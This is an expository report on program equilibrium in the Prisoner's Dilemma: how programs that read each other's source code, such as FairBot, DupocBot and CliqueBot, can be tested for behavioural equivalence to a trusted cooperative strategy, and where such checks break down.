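# Testing whether an opponent's program behaves like a known cooperative strategy

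## Programs that read each other, and what it means to behave the same

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other program's source code as input and returns an action for its owner. Researchers have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly because they allow stable cooperation where ordinary game theory predicts none. A player can read the opponent's program (the *rival program*) but may still not know what it will do. One way to find out is to check whether it behaves like a *reference program*, whose behaviour the player already knows and trusts.

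### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, illustrates it with two programmers who decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best by keeping a closed disk while the other's stays open. These are the payoffs in Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, with player 1's payoff first:

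| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player who defects instead of cooperating gains one point and makes the other lose three. So both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

Now let programs play. Write p(q) for the action that program p returns when its input is the source code of q. If the players submit p and q, the actions are p(q) and q(p), and the table gives the payoffs. Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays as it is. He then gives a very short program that changes the outcome of the game: if the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise defect. Later authors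 call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so nobody gains by deviating. (Tennenholtz extends the trick to other games. Roughly, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by their own choices and that leave each of them no worse off than under the others' punishment.)

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that one added comment makes it defect, and that a C++ version and a Python version will defect against each other. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld adds that the same happens if one program has an extra space, or if one author writes "if equal, cooperate, else defect" and another writes "if different, defect,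 else cooperate". Two people who want the same thing and each write a correct program for it end up with 1 point each unless they have agreed on every character beforehand. A list of approved texts would help a little, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that somebody must then decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation, when we would like the program to work that out itself.

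A program can also look cooperative in its text and still defect. In the same interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, from around 2014, in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Some reference programs

Most discussion of program games is about a few small programs. In the pseudocode below, each program takes the opponent's source code as input and also has access to its own.

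```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent):
    return D

FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) = C:
        return C
    return D

DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    if there is a proof, at most k characters long,
       that opponent(DupocBot(k)) = C:
        return C
    return D

epsilon-GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability epsilon: return C
    otherwise: return opponent(epsilon-GroundedFairBot)
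```

FairBot comes from Barasz and colleagues. It searches for formal proofs in a system such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers). As long as that system proves only true statements, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates when its opponent defects. Strictly speaking, FairBot is not a program, because a search through all possible proofs may never end. DupocBot(k) avoids this problem by limiting the length of the proof. Its name abbreviates "defect unless proof of cooperation", and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives its code in Python.

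Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to wait for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove that "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can already prove P. Applied to two FairBots, the theorem yields a proof that both cooperate. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, so two copies of DupocBot(k) also cooperate once k is large enough.

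The last program, from *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability epsilon it cooperates outright, and otherwise it runs the opponent on its own source code and copies the result. Without the epsilon chance, two such programs would call each other forever. If both use the same epsilon, each call has that chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after 1/epsilon calls on average (20 calls if epsilon is 0.05). The last call returns C, and every call above it copies that C.

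The drawback is that the program is slightly exploitable, since it still cooperates with DefectBot with probability epsilon. With the payoffs above, a defector earns 1 + 3·epsilon on average. That is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation as long as epsilon is at most 2/3, which is also the upper limit in Oesterheld's equilibrium result for these payoffs.

### Behavioural equivalence

A small table can show how these programs behave against one another. Each row is a program, and each column is an opponent. The entries follow from the definitions, except those for matches between conditional cooperators (programs that check whether the opponent cooperates before cooperating themselves), which come from results by Barasz and colleagues and by Oesterheld.

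| Program | vs CooperateBot | vs DefectBot | vs CliqueBot | vs FairBot | vs epsilon-GroundedFairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| CliqueBot | D | D | C | D | D |
| FairBot | C | D | D | C | C |
| epsilon-GroundedFairBot | C | C with probability epsilon | C with probability epsilon | C | C |

Two programs p and q are *behaviourally equivalent* over a set X of inputs if p(x) = q(x) for every x in X. An input on which they differ is a *distinguishing input*. Whether two programs are equivalent depends on X, so one should always specify it. For example, if X contains only CooperateBot, FairBot and epsilon-GroundedFairBot, then FairBot is equivalent over X to CooperateBot, a program that anyone can exploit. If X also contains DefectBot, the two are no longer equivalent.

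Similarity in source code is often a poor guide to whether two programs are equivalent under this definition. DupocBot(10) and DefectBot have very different source code, but they are equivalent over every set of inputs. No proof about an opponent fits into ten characters in any reasonable notation, so DupocBot(10) always defects. DupocBot(10) and DupocBot(1,000,000,000) differ only in a number, but they act differently against CooperateBot. DupocBot(1,000,000,000) cooperates because its longer limit leaves ample room for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

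CliqueBot and a reformatted copy of it behave differently, as Filan observes in the interview. Each version cooperates when given its own source code and defects on every other input, including the other version's source. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, remarks that CliqueBot refuses to cooperate with a program that is functionally identical but formatted differently. This is a natural description, but the two versions are equivalent only over sets of programs that contain neither of them.

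FairBot has a milder form of the same problem. An opponent might cooperate only with one exact text of FairBot. FairBot with that text would cooperate with it, but a copy with an added comment would find no proof that the opponent cooperates, and would defect. So if X contains opponents that respond to a program's exact text, even a harmless edit can destroy equivalence. One remedy is to restrict X to opponents that respond only to behaviour. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) say that one advantage of simulation-based programs is that they treat two programs the same if the two behave the same.

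Some programs never return an answer. Oesterheld's 2022 note allows a convention under which failing to halt counts as defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts both players to a finite set of programs, each of which halts on every other. A program's behaviour over that set is then one row of a finite table, like the rows above, and two programs are equivalent if their rows agree. The set of all programs has no such finite table, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent over it.

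In the one-round games discussed so far, the input is an opponent's source code. In a repeated game, the relevant input is the history of both players' moves. Tit for tat, for instance, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld designed epsilon-GroundedFairBot as its one-shot counterpart. Tit for tat and a strategy that always cooperates behave identically as long as the opponent cooperates, but any history that ends with a defection by the opponent distinguishes them.

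With two actions per player, each round has four possible results, so a ten-round game has 349,525 histories on which a program may have to choose a move, counting the empty one. Most of these are irrelevant for deterministic programs. A program that follows tit for tat can never reach a history in which it failed to copy the opponent, so only the opponent's moves can vary, which leaves 1,023 histories. If another deterministic program agrees with tit for tat on those, it will play exactly like tit for tat in every ten-round match.

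Two randomised programs are equivalent if they return each action with the same probability on every input in X. Cooper and colleagues handle such programs by making them deterministic and feeding them a sequence of random numbers as an extra input, and Oesterheld does much the same with random bits. With this extra input, "the same" could mean either that the programs' probabilities match or that they return the same action whenever they receive the same random input. For example, with epsilon = 1/8, one version of epsilon-GroundedFairBot might cooperate outright when its first three random bits are all 0, and another when they are all 1. These versions are equivalent in the sense used here because their probabilities match, but they can return different actions when given identical random bits.

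Equal probabilities are enough when each program has its own source of randomness, but not in the variant that Cooper and colleagues call a correlated program game, where the programs also read a shared random sequence. If one program cooperates when the first shared number is below one half, and another cooperates when it is one half or above, each cooperates half the time but they never cooperate together. In that setting, one has to treat the shared sequence as part of the input and compare the programs on each of its values.

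### Three questions about a rival

A player who holds the rival's source code may want to know what the rival plays against the player's own program, whether the rival has some general property, or whether it matches the reference program everywhere. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

A player can often learn what the rival plays against the player's own program by running the rival on that program's source code, provided that the run ends. If the player knew that the rival matched the reference everywhere, they would also know what it does against all the other opponents in X, including ones that the player has not submitted and may never meet.

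A property lies somewhere in between. Being unexploitable, for example, concerns every match a program could play. Barasz and colleagues build a test for a simpler property into PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot for no gain, and the second condition stops PrudentBot from doing the same.

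The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows how a property check can fail. The goal was to recognise "nice" programs, meaning programs that will not try to exploit an opponent they expect to cooperate. The first attempt runs the rival against CooperateBot and cooperates if the rival does. A rival can beat this test by first running its opponent on an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the rival also returns C and passes. When the opponent is the testing program, it tries to run the empty input as a program and crashes, and the rival then defects. The tester cooperates because the rival passed the test, and gets 0. Patching this trick does not help, because a rival that sees its opponent's source code can always tell a naive test opponent from the real one.

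Correctly determining that a program has some property may not be enough to predict how a match will go. The same post describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. BudgetBot is nice by the post's definition, but it will still defect against a cooperative opponent that takes too long to simulate.

Matching the reference is a much stricter requirement than cooperating with it. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot, epsilon-GroundedFairBot and two other proof-based designs all cooperate with one another, under a mild condition on the settings of one of them. But FairBot and epsilon-GroundedFairBot act differently against DefectBot, as the table shows, so a player who accepted only exact matches to FairBot would reject a good partner. A distinguishing input proves that the rival behaves differently from the reference, but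 the player still has to examine that input to judge whether the difference matters.

There are three main ways to check whether a rival program behaves like a reference strategy. *Differential testing* runs both programs on the same inputs and reports any difference in output. *Property-based testing* checks a general statement about the rival, such as "it never cooperates in a match in which the opponent defects", on many generated inputs. *Formal equivalence checking* either proves that the two programs agree on every input in the stated set or finds an input on which they differ.

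Proof can also answer narrower questions, such as whether the other player cooperates. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) want to write "I'll cooperate if his program has the same behaviour as mine" but judge it unrealistic for a real programming language. They instead use model checking, an automatic way of verifying statements about systems that usually have finitely many states, and represent each strategy as a small decision tree. A player's program can then base its move on whether the other player cooperates, even if the two programs' texts differ.

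## What equivalence to a cooperative program guarantees, and what it leaves out

Suppose a player has proved that a rival program P is behaviourally equivalent to a reference program R on every possible input. Such proofs are hard to obtain, but it helps to know what one would establish.

Let M be the program that the player submits. If the rival program P is equivalent to the reference program R, then P(M) = R(M), meaning that P makes the same move against M as R would. So if R(M) = C, the player can rely on P to cooperate. This is true for every M, including programs the player has not written yet. P cannot contain a hidden rule that makes it defect where R would cooperate, because any opponent that triggered the rule would be an input on which P and R differ.

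A player can write this reasoning into a program. Call it EquivBot:

```
EquivBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent is equivalent to FairBot:
        return C
    return D
```

Like FairBot, EquivBot is an idealised program. It cooperates with FairBot because FairBot is equivalent to itself. FairBot can prove this, so it cooperates back. Any other opponent that EquivBot accepts as equivalent makes the same moves as FairBot, so it cooperates with EquivBot too, which makes EquivBot unexploitable.

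However, the proof covers only one of the two moves in a match. When P meets an opponent O, P's payoff depends on P(O), which equals R(O), and on O(P), which may differ from O(R) because O reads P's source code rather than R's.

### Same moves, different treatment

Two more small programs show how much this can matter:

```
Wrapper(opponent):
    return FairBot(opponent)

TextBot(opponent):
    if opponent's text is exactly the text of FairBot:
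        return C
    return D
```

Wrapper passes its opponent to FairBot and returns FairBot's answer, so the two programs are equivalent on every input. The FairBot inside Wrapper searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, not with Wrapper. When FairBot meets TextBot, it finds such a proof, and both programs cooperate and get 3. When Wrapper meets TextBot, the FairBot inside finds the same proof, so Wrapper cooperates. But Wrapper's text differs from FairBot's, so TextBot defects and gets 4 while Wrapper gets 0.

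Wrapper is exploitable even though it never makes a move that FairBot would not make. The same is true of any program that is equivalent to FairBot on all inputs but has different text, since it must cooperate with TextBot, and TextBot will defect. This matters to a player who wants to submit such a program, though it does no harm to one who only wants cooperation from the rival. Someone who translates FairBot into a faster language loses FairBot's protection against exploitation, even with a proof that the translation makes all the same moves.

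Programs that react to an exact text also appear in the literature. Critch and colleagues define a mirror image of DupocBot called CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), and Duclaux and colleagues add CupodTrollBot, which defects only against the literal text of CupodBot:

```
CupodBot(k)(opponent):
    if there is a proof, of length at most k,
       that opponent(CupodBot(k)) = D:
        return D
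    return C

CupodTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    if there is a proof, of length at most k,
       that opponent is literally CupodBot(k):
        return D
    return C
```

CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. When it meets CupodTrollBot and k is large enough, both defect. If CupodBot is put in a wrapper like the one above, the wrapped version makes the same move and defects, but CupodTrollBot cooperates because it does not find the text of CupodBot. The wrapped version therefore exploits its opponent.

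A companion program, DupocTrollBot, defects only if the opponent's source code is exactly DupocBot's. Duclaux and colleagues compare how it plays against DupocBot and against CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. DupocBot and CIMCIC make the same move against each of the eight programs in the paper's main library, though a few of these results depend on an assumption about an open question in proof length. DupocTrollBot nevertheless defects against DupocBot and cooperates with CIMCIC.

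The difference has a small effect in simulated populations where programs with higher payoffs become more common. With the eight programs alone, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. With the two trolls added, 97.5% did. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot but not with DupocBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage when DupocBot is rare. With CIMCIC and its mirror image also added, all the populations reached full cooperation again.

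An opponent can treat equivalent programs differently without looking for any particular text. If we insert ten billion random characters of unused code into CooperateBot before the line that returns C, the padded program still cooperates with everyone. DupocBot(1,000,000,000) cooperates with the original, but it cooperates with the padded version only if it finds a proof about that version within its length limit. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to describe the program somehow. Ten billion random characters almost certainly have no short description, so no proof fits within the limit. DupocBot therefore defects, and the padded program gets 0 instead of the 3 that CooperateBot gets.

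In some proof systems, a program's length alone may not be enough to stop DupocBot from analysing it efficiently. Critch and colleagues let the sentence to be proved refer to the opponent as "opp", so it stays short however long the program is. In their system, the extra code would have to make the reasoning long, for instance by running a huge calculation that could lead to defection but never does. They note that a "spaghetti code" program gets no reward from DupocBot for cooperating if DupocBot cannot analyse it efficiently.

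CupodTrollBot may be an example. It cooperates with DupocBot(k) at every k, but only because its proof search finds nothing. DupocBot(k) would need a proof of length at most k that a search of length k fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

### Two honest FairBots

The same dependence on text causes trouble even without deception. Suppose two authors independently write FairBot-A and FairBot-B, which differ only in variable names. Each program searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with its own text. Both are unexploitable, and they cooperate with each other.

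Suppose TextBot cooperates only with programs whose text matches FairBot-A's exactly. As with the added comment earlier, FairBot-A cooperates with TextBot and FairBot-B defects. Anyone can write a TextBot for any text, so a player who requires a program to behave like FairBot-A against every possible opponent must reject every honest rewrite of FairBot-A.

| Program facing TextBot | Its move | TextBot's move | Its payoff | Equivalent to FairBot-A | Unexploitable |
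|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot-A | C | C | 3 | yes | yes |
| Wrapper around FairBot-A | C | D | 0 | yes | no |
| FairBot-B | D | D | 1 | no | yes |

So a player who requires strict equivalence accepts the imitation that lacks FairBot's protection and rejects the good-faith rewrite that still has it.

### Why similar text is not enough

Relaxing the requirement to accept any program whose text is close to the reference is a bad idea, because a small difference in text can change whether a program cooperates. For example, exchanging C and D throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. Yet when the two meet with the same k, DupocBot defects and gets 4, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for every k and checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

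The proof relies on the symmetry between DupocBot and CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues build a proof system in which C and D stand for the numbers 0 and 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping C and D in any valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so swapping them in both programs also swaps the moves the programs make. But this swap turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves when they play each other. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

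Critch and colleagues had conjectured this result for large k. They explained that the symmetry argument did not yet work because the letters C and D are not exchanged inside the program's proof checker. The new result therefore holds for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues constructed, but may not hold for others.

The two programs' moves are surprisingly alike. This table shows them for large k, with each program's own payoff in brackets:

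| Program | vs CooperateBot | vs DefectBot | vs DupocBot | vs CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | C (3) | D (1) | C (3) | D (4) |
| CupodBot | C (3) | D (1) | C (0) | D (1) |

DupocBot and CupodBot are behaviourally equivalent against these four opponents. Their payoffs differ because DupocBot and CupodBot, as opponents, treat the two programs differently. But when a search finds nothing, for example because the opponent's code is too long to analyse, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

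Reading the code carefully may not help much either. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot does against its own copy. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that it defects, but it cooperates.

### Two ways to repair the definition

One repair is to compare programs only on opponents that treat equivalent programs alike. This would exclude TextBot, which treats FairBot and Wrapper differently. But this definition is circular, because to know which opponents qualify, you must already know which programs are equivalent.

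To address this problem, Filan suggests in his interview with Oesterheld that a program could count as "impartial" if it acts identically on impartial programs. The recursion might then need only one simple program to start from. Oesterheld replies that his paper with Cooper and Conitzer has a recursive definition of simulation-based programs that partly addresses the problem.

The idea can be defined in levels, though this definition is this report's own and comes from neither source. The first level contains CooperateBot and DefectBot, which ignore their input. Each later level adds every program that treats two opponents alike whenever those opponents make the same moves against all the programs in earlier levels. No level includes TextBot, CliqueBot or the trolls. Two differently written copies of DupocBot(k) make the same move against every program in the levels, except where a proof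 fits within the limit for one copy but not for the other.

With this repair, the guarantee that P(M) = R(M) applies only if the player's own program M is in the restricted set. DupocBot(k) is not in that set, since it treats CooperateBot and the padded version differently. Simulation-based programs, such as those of Cooper and colleagues, suit this approach better because they respond only to behaviour.

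Another repair is to compare the programs after substituting the same text for each program's own name. To do this, write FairBot with its own source code as a separate input:

```
FairBot(self, opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(self) = C:
        return C
    return D
```

The player then compares the rival with the reference on every pair of inputs, always giving both programs the same text for self. FairBot-A and FairBot-B agree on every pair, but Wrapper does not agree with them because it searches for a proof about FairBot's text, whatever text it receives as self. This method, too, is derived here from the definitions, not taken from a paper.

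Substitution also preserves unexploitability, which strict equivalence lost. FairBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with whatever text FairBot receives as self. A rival that agrees with FairBot on every pair of inputs does the same. In a real match, self is the rival's own source code, so the rival cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it. However, the player no longer knows that P(M) = R(M), only that P makes the move R would make if it received P's text as self. If M treats the texts of P and R alike, the two moves are usually the same.

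The weak point is finding where a program refers to itself. A program can rebuild its own text from pieces instead of reading it from the input called self. A genuine FairBot written this way would look like Wrapper, and the player would reject it.

### What an input-output comparison does not cover

Behavioural equivalence concerns only the action that a program returns. Programs differ in other ways that can affect the result of a game.

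Equivalence to a cooperative program doesn't guarantee a similar running time. Filan took part in a tournament on the prediction site Manifold that disqualified any program that ran for too long. In such a tournament, a slow program can lose to opponents that a faster one with the same moves would beat. Cooper and colleagues describe simulation-based programs that share a random sequence and finish with probability 1, but whose expected running time is infinite if at least two of them use an epsilon below 1/2. The number of simulations at least doubles at every level, and most of them are duplicates. Storing and reusing earlier results makes the expected time finite without changing the programs' moves.

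Some programs never halt, so a proof of equivalence has to account for them. If it shows only that P and R return the same action whenever both halt, P may still run forever on an input where R cooperates. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined when programs do not halt, and restrict which programs players may submit so that nobody can avoid halting as a strategy.

An opponent may also observe how a program reaches its answer. In one version of the game that Cooper and colleagues study, each program has a private source of random numbers. If a program reads its private numbers, their simulator records a special symbol instead of an action, because no general procedure can determine whether the numbers affected the output. A program that reads a random number and ignores it therefore looks different from one that never reads it, and opponents can punish it for reading it.

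A program might also do something besides return an action, such as delete a file or send a message. Two programs can both return C while only one copies the opponent's private data. To rule this out, a player testing for equivalence would have to count these effects as part of the output.

Stored state causes a similar problem with inputs. A program that keeps a counter on disk could play like FairBot for its first hundred matches and then always defect, because its action depends on the counter as well as the opponent's source code. The remedy is to treat the counter, the clock and anything else the program can read as part of the input.

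Finally, the program the player checked has to be the one that runs. Program games assume this. In the Python code of Critch and colleagues, each program comes with a copy of its own source, and the paper assumes the copy is valid. If an opponent attached FairBot's source to DefectBot, proofs about that source would still be correct, but they wouldn't apply to the program that runs. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. Even if a donor proved that the code is equivalent to a trusted program, they would still have to believe that the charity uses it.

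Even a genuine copy of a cooperative program may behave differently from the original. Cooper and colleagues mention games in which the programs are prompts that language models interpret. Two players could submit the same prompt and get different behaviour if different models interpret it, so the comparison has to include the model as well as the prompt.

### Does equivalence demand too much?

A player who only wants the rival to cooperate with M can accept many programs that are not equivalent to the reference. If DupocBot is both M and the reference, six of the eight programs in the main library of Duclaux and colleagues cooperate with M at large k, including DupocBot itself. Few of them behave like DupocBot against other opponents. CooperateBot, for example, cooperates with DefectBot, unlike DupocBot. Critch and colleagues add that DupocBot achieves mutual cooperation with a broad class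 of programs, roughly those that always cooperate with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify.

A strict equivalence requirement can prevent even identical programs from cooperating. EquivBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot is not equivalent to FairBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so EquivBot is not equivalent to FairBot either. If two players both submit EquivBot, each program fails the other's test, so both programs defect and both players get 1, even though each program would have cooperated with FairBot.

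One could change the rule to "cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent is equivalent to me". With no limit on proof length, copies following this rule cooperate even if they are written differently. Suppose there were a proof that copies A and B are equivalent. Then any opponent provably equivalent to A would be provably equivalent to B, and vice versa, so A and B would always make the same move. Thus, if their equivalence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, their equivalence is therefore provable, and they cooperate. (This argument is also the report's own reasoning.) But they still defect against FairBot, which would have cooperated with them if they had cooperated with it.

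Full equivalence is more useful when the player needs to predict more than one match. For a single match, the transfer argument at the start of this section requires only one direction of equivalence. If P cooperates whenever R does, and R cooperates with M, then P cooperates with M. Whether P also cooperates where R would defect doesn't matter to M's owner. CooperateBot and other programs more generous than the reference would satisfy this one-sided condition.

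## When equivalence can be proved

No algorithm can take any two programs and correctly decide whether they are equivalent. The proof is short. Let T be any program that takes no input. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such T, whether T eventually halts. Now use T to build a player:

```
Sleeper(opponent):
    n = length of opponent's source code
    run T for n steps
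    if T has halted: return D
    return C
```

Sleeper always returns an answer, because it runs T for a limited number of steps. If T never halts, Sleeper cooperates with everyone, so it is equivalent to CooperateBot. If T halts after 5,000 steps, Sleeper defects against every opponent whose source code has at least 5,000 characters. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program is equivalent to CooperateBot could therefore tell whether any given T halts, which no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this. No algorithm can decide which programs have a property if the property concerns only what a program computes and some programs have it while others lack it.

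If Sleeper differs from CooperateBot, a player who tests it against one opponent after another will eventually find an input that distinguishes them. If the two are equivalent, that search never ends. Searching for a proof of equivalence doesn't always help, because some of these equivalences are true but have no proof in Peano Arithmetic. If every Sleeper equivalent to CooperateBot had such a proof, one could search for a proof and a distinguishing input at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed. That would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

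Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly decides equivalence for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs and algorithms for restricted classes of programs. A player can also accept only programs that come with a proof of equivalence, which leaves the rival's author to find the proof. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, and an author who wants to be trusted can write code that is easy to analyse. However, the player will turn away some programs that are equivalent to the reference but whose authors found no proof.

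### Strategies with finitely many states

Many strategies for repeated games need very little memory. A finite-state strategy has a fixed list of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the current state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. The table describes tit for tat and a three-state variant, here called SlowForgiver, which is slower to cooperate again after two defections in a row.

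| Strategy | State | Move | Next state after opponent's C | Next state after opponent's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | A (start) | C | A | B |
| Tit for tat | B | D | A | B |
| SlowForgiver | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| SlowForgiver | 2 | D | 1 | 3 |
| SlowForgiver | 3 | D | 2 | 3 |

An algorithm can decide whether two such strategies are equivalent over histories of every length. The standard method, called the product construction, feeds the same opponent moves to both strategies and records which pairs of states they reach:

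| Pair of states | Moves | Next pair after C | Next pair after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and 1 | C, C | A and 1 | B and 2 |
| B and 2 | D, D | A and 1 | B and 3 |
| B and 3 | D, D | A and 2 | B and 3 |
| A and 2 | C, D | | |

The strategies disagree in the last row. The opponent reaches it from the start by defecting twice and then cooperating. Tit for tat then cooperates while SlowForgiver defects, so the history D, D, C distinguishes them.

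Suppose we change SlowForgiver so that it goes from state 3 to state 1 when the opponent cooperates. The two strategies then reach only the first three pairs in the table, and they make the same move in each. Checking these three pairs therefore proves that the strategies make the same move after every history, however long.

The method always finishes, since strategies with m and n states have at most m × n pairs of states to check. If the strategies differ, they differ after some history of at most m + n − 2 opponent moves. Here that bound is 3, the length of the distinguishing history.

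The main limitation is that the player needs the table of states. A strategy that counts rounds up to a million has at least a million states, and somebody has to extract them from its code. A program that reads source code of unlimited length may not have a finite table.

### Ordinary code

Software engineers have built tools that compare two pieces of code directly to catch mistakes in rewrites and compilers. The people who wrote that code were not usually hiding anything, but a finished proof is valid whatever the programmer intended. However, most of these tools check only part of a program's behaviour, so a deceptive programmer can put a defection in the unchecked part.

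Here is tit for tat as a function of the round number and the opponent's last move, together with a rival that has a hidden rule:

```
Reference(round, last):
    if round > 1 and last == D: return D
    return C

Rival(round, last):
    if round == 1: return C
    if round == 777: return D
    return last
```

A test that picks a random round between 1 and a million and a random last move has one chance in two million of exposing the rule. Symbolic execution finds it at once. KLEE, a well-known symbolic execution tool that Cadar, Dunbar and Engler published in 2008, runs a program with symbols in place of actual values. At each branch, it follows both sides and records the condition for each. Reference has two paths and Rival has three, so there are six pairs to check. For each pair, a solver searches for values that satisfy both sets of conditions but lead to different moves. It finds round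 = 777 and last = C.

If we delete the hidden rule, four combinations remain, and none of them produces a difference in a real game. But the solver could still report round = 0 and last = D, where Reference cooperates and Rival defects. No game has a round 0, so the player has to specify that rounds start at 1. UC-KLEE, an extension by Ramos and Engler that can compare two functions without running the programs around them, often has this problem. It lacks information about which inputs the surrounding code allows, so it may report differences that can never occur.

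Loops are harder. The next two versions of tit for tat read the opponent's whole history, oldest move first:

```
LoopA(history):
    answer = C
    for move in history:
        if move == D: answer = D
        else: answer = C
    return answer

LoopB(history):
    answer = C
    for move in history:
        answer = move
    return answer
```

LoopA branches at every move, so it has 1,024 paths for histories of ten moves and 2^776 for the history before round 777. Following each path separately is infeasible at that length, and checking histories up to any fixed length would still miss the longer ones.

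Godlin and Strichman's method, regression verification, can prove that LoopA and LoopB are equivalent. It first turns each loop into a function that processes one move and then calls itself on the rest of the history. It then assumes that these inner calls return the same result whenever they receive the same arguments, which leaves only a single step to check. LoopA sets the answer to D if the move is D and to C otherwise, while LoopB copies the move. Every move is either C or D, so both versions pass the same answer to the next call. By induction, they agree on histories of every length.

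This works because the two loops have the same structure. It doesn't work for Reference and LoopA, even though both play tit for tat, because Reference has no loop and so no inner call to match with LoopA's. Even when the basic method works, it proves only that the programs agree whenever both halt.

Translation validation checks one output of a compiler at a time. For example, a compiler might simplify LoopA into LoopB. Alive2, which Lopes and colleagues presented in 2021, translates the code before and after such a change into logical formulas. A solver searches for an input on which the new code does something the old code did not allow. The check runs in only one direction because a compiler may choose any behaviour where the original code leaves the result undefined. Alive2 also unrolls loops only a fixed number of times, so with a limit of 8 it will miss a rule that LoopB applies only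 after 776 moves.

One-shot program games add another difficulty, because the input is the opponent's source code. A tool can treat each character as a symbol, which is manageable if the program only compares the text with a fixed string. If the program runs or analyses the opponent's code, the number of paths grows very quickly. An interpreter does something different for each instruction it reads, so exploring all its paths amounts to exploring every program up to some length.

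Sometimes the tool can avoid looking inside the difficult part. Suppose the rival is a rewrite of DupocBot(k):

```
Rewrite(k)(opponent):
    found = proof_search(k, opponent, claim)
    if not found: return D
    return C
```

DupocBot and Rewrite both return C if their search succeeds and D otherwise. If both call the same search with the same arguments, they are equivalent, whatever the search does internally. But as with the two honest FairBots, each program's claim refers to its own text, so the arguments differ and the proof of equivalence fails unless both programs receive the same text as `self`.

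### Programs that reason about proofs

To compare programs that search for proofs of different statements, we have to reason about provability itself. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge instead use model checking to look for pairs of moves that fit both programs' rules. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several such pairs or none. If each program cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one program copies its opponent's move and the other does the opposite of its opponent's move, no pair fits.

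Barasz and colleagues define modal agents, which avoid this problem because they respond only to what is provable. Let Q stand for "the opponent cooperates with me", and write □Q for "PA proves Q". The simplest modal agents have rank 0, and their rules are formulas in which every Q appears inside a □. FairBot's formula is □Q. Agents of higher rank can also consider how the opponent plays against simpler modal agents. PrudentBot, for example, checks that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

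When two modal agents meet, their formulas always have exactly one solution, and an algorithm can find it. The calculation uses a ladder of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a simple case of what logicians call a Kripke frame. It follows these rules:

- "PA proves s" counts as true at a level if s is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every such statement counts as true there.
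- PA really does prove s if s is true at every level.
- The agents' real moves are the ones that the calculation settles on as the levels go up.

When FairBot plays itself, it cooperates at level 0 because every "PA proves" statement counts as true there. It cooperates at level 1 because its copy cooperates at level 0, and the same reasoning applies at every later level. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0 but defects from level 1 on, so its real move is to defect.

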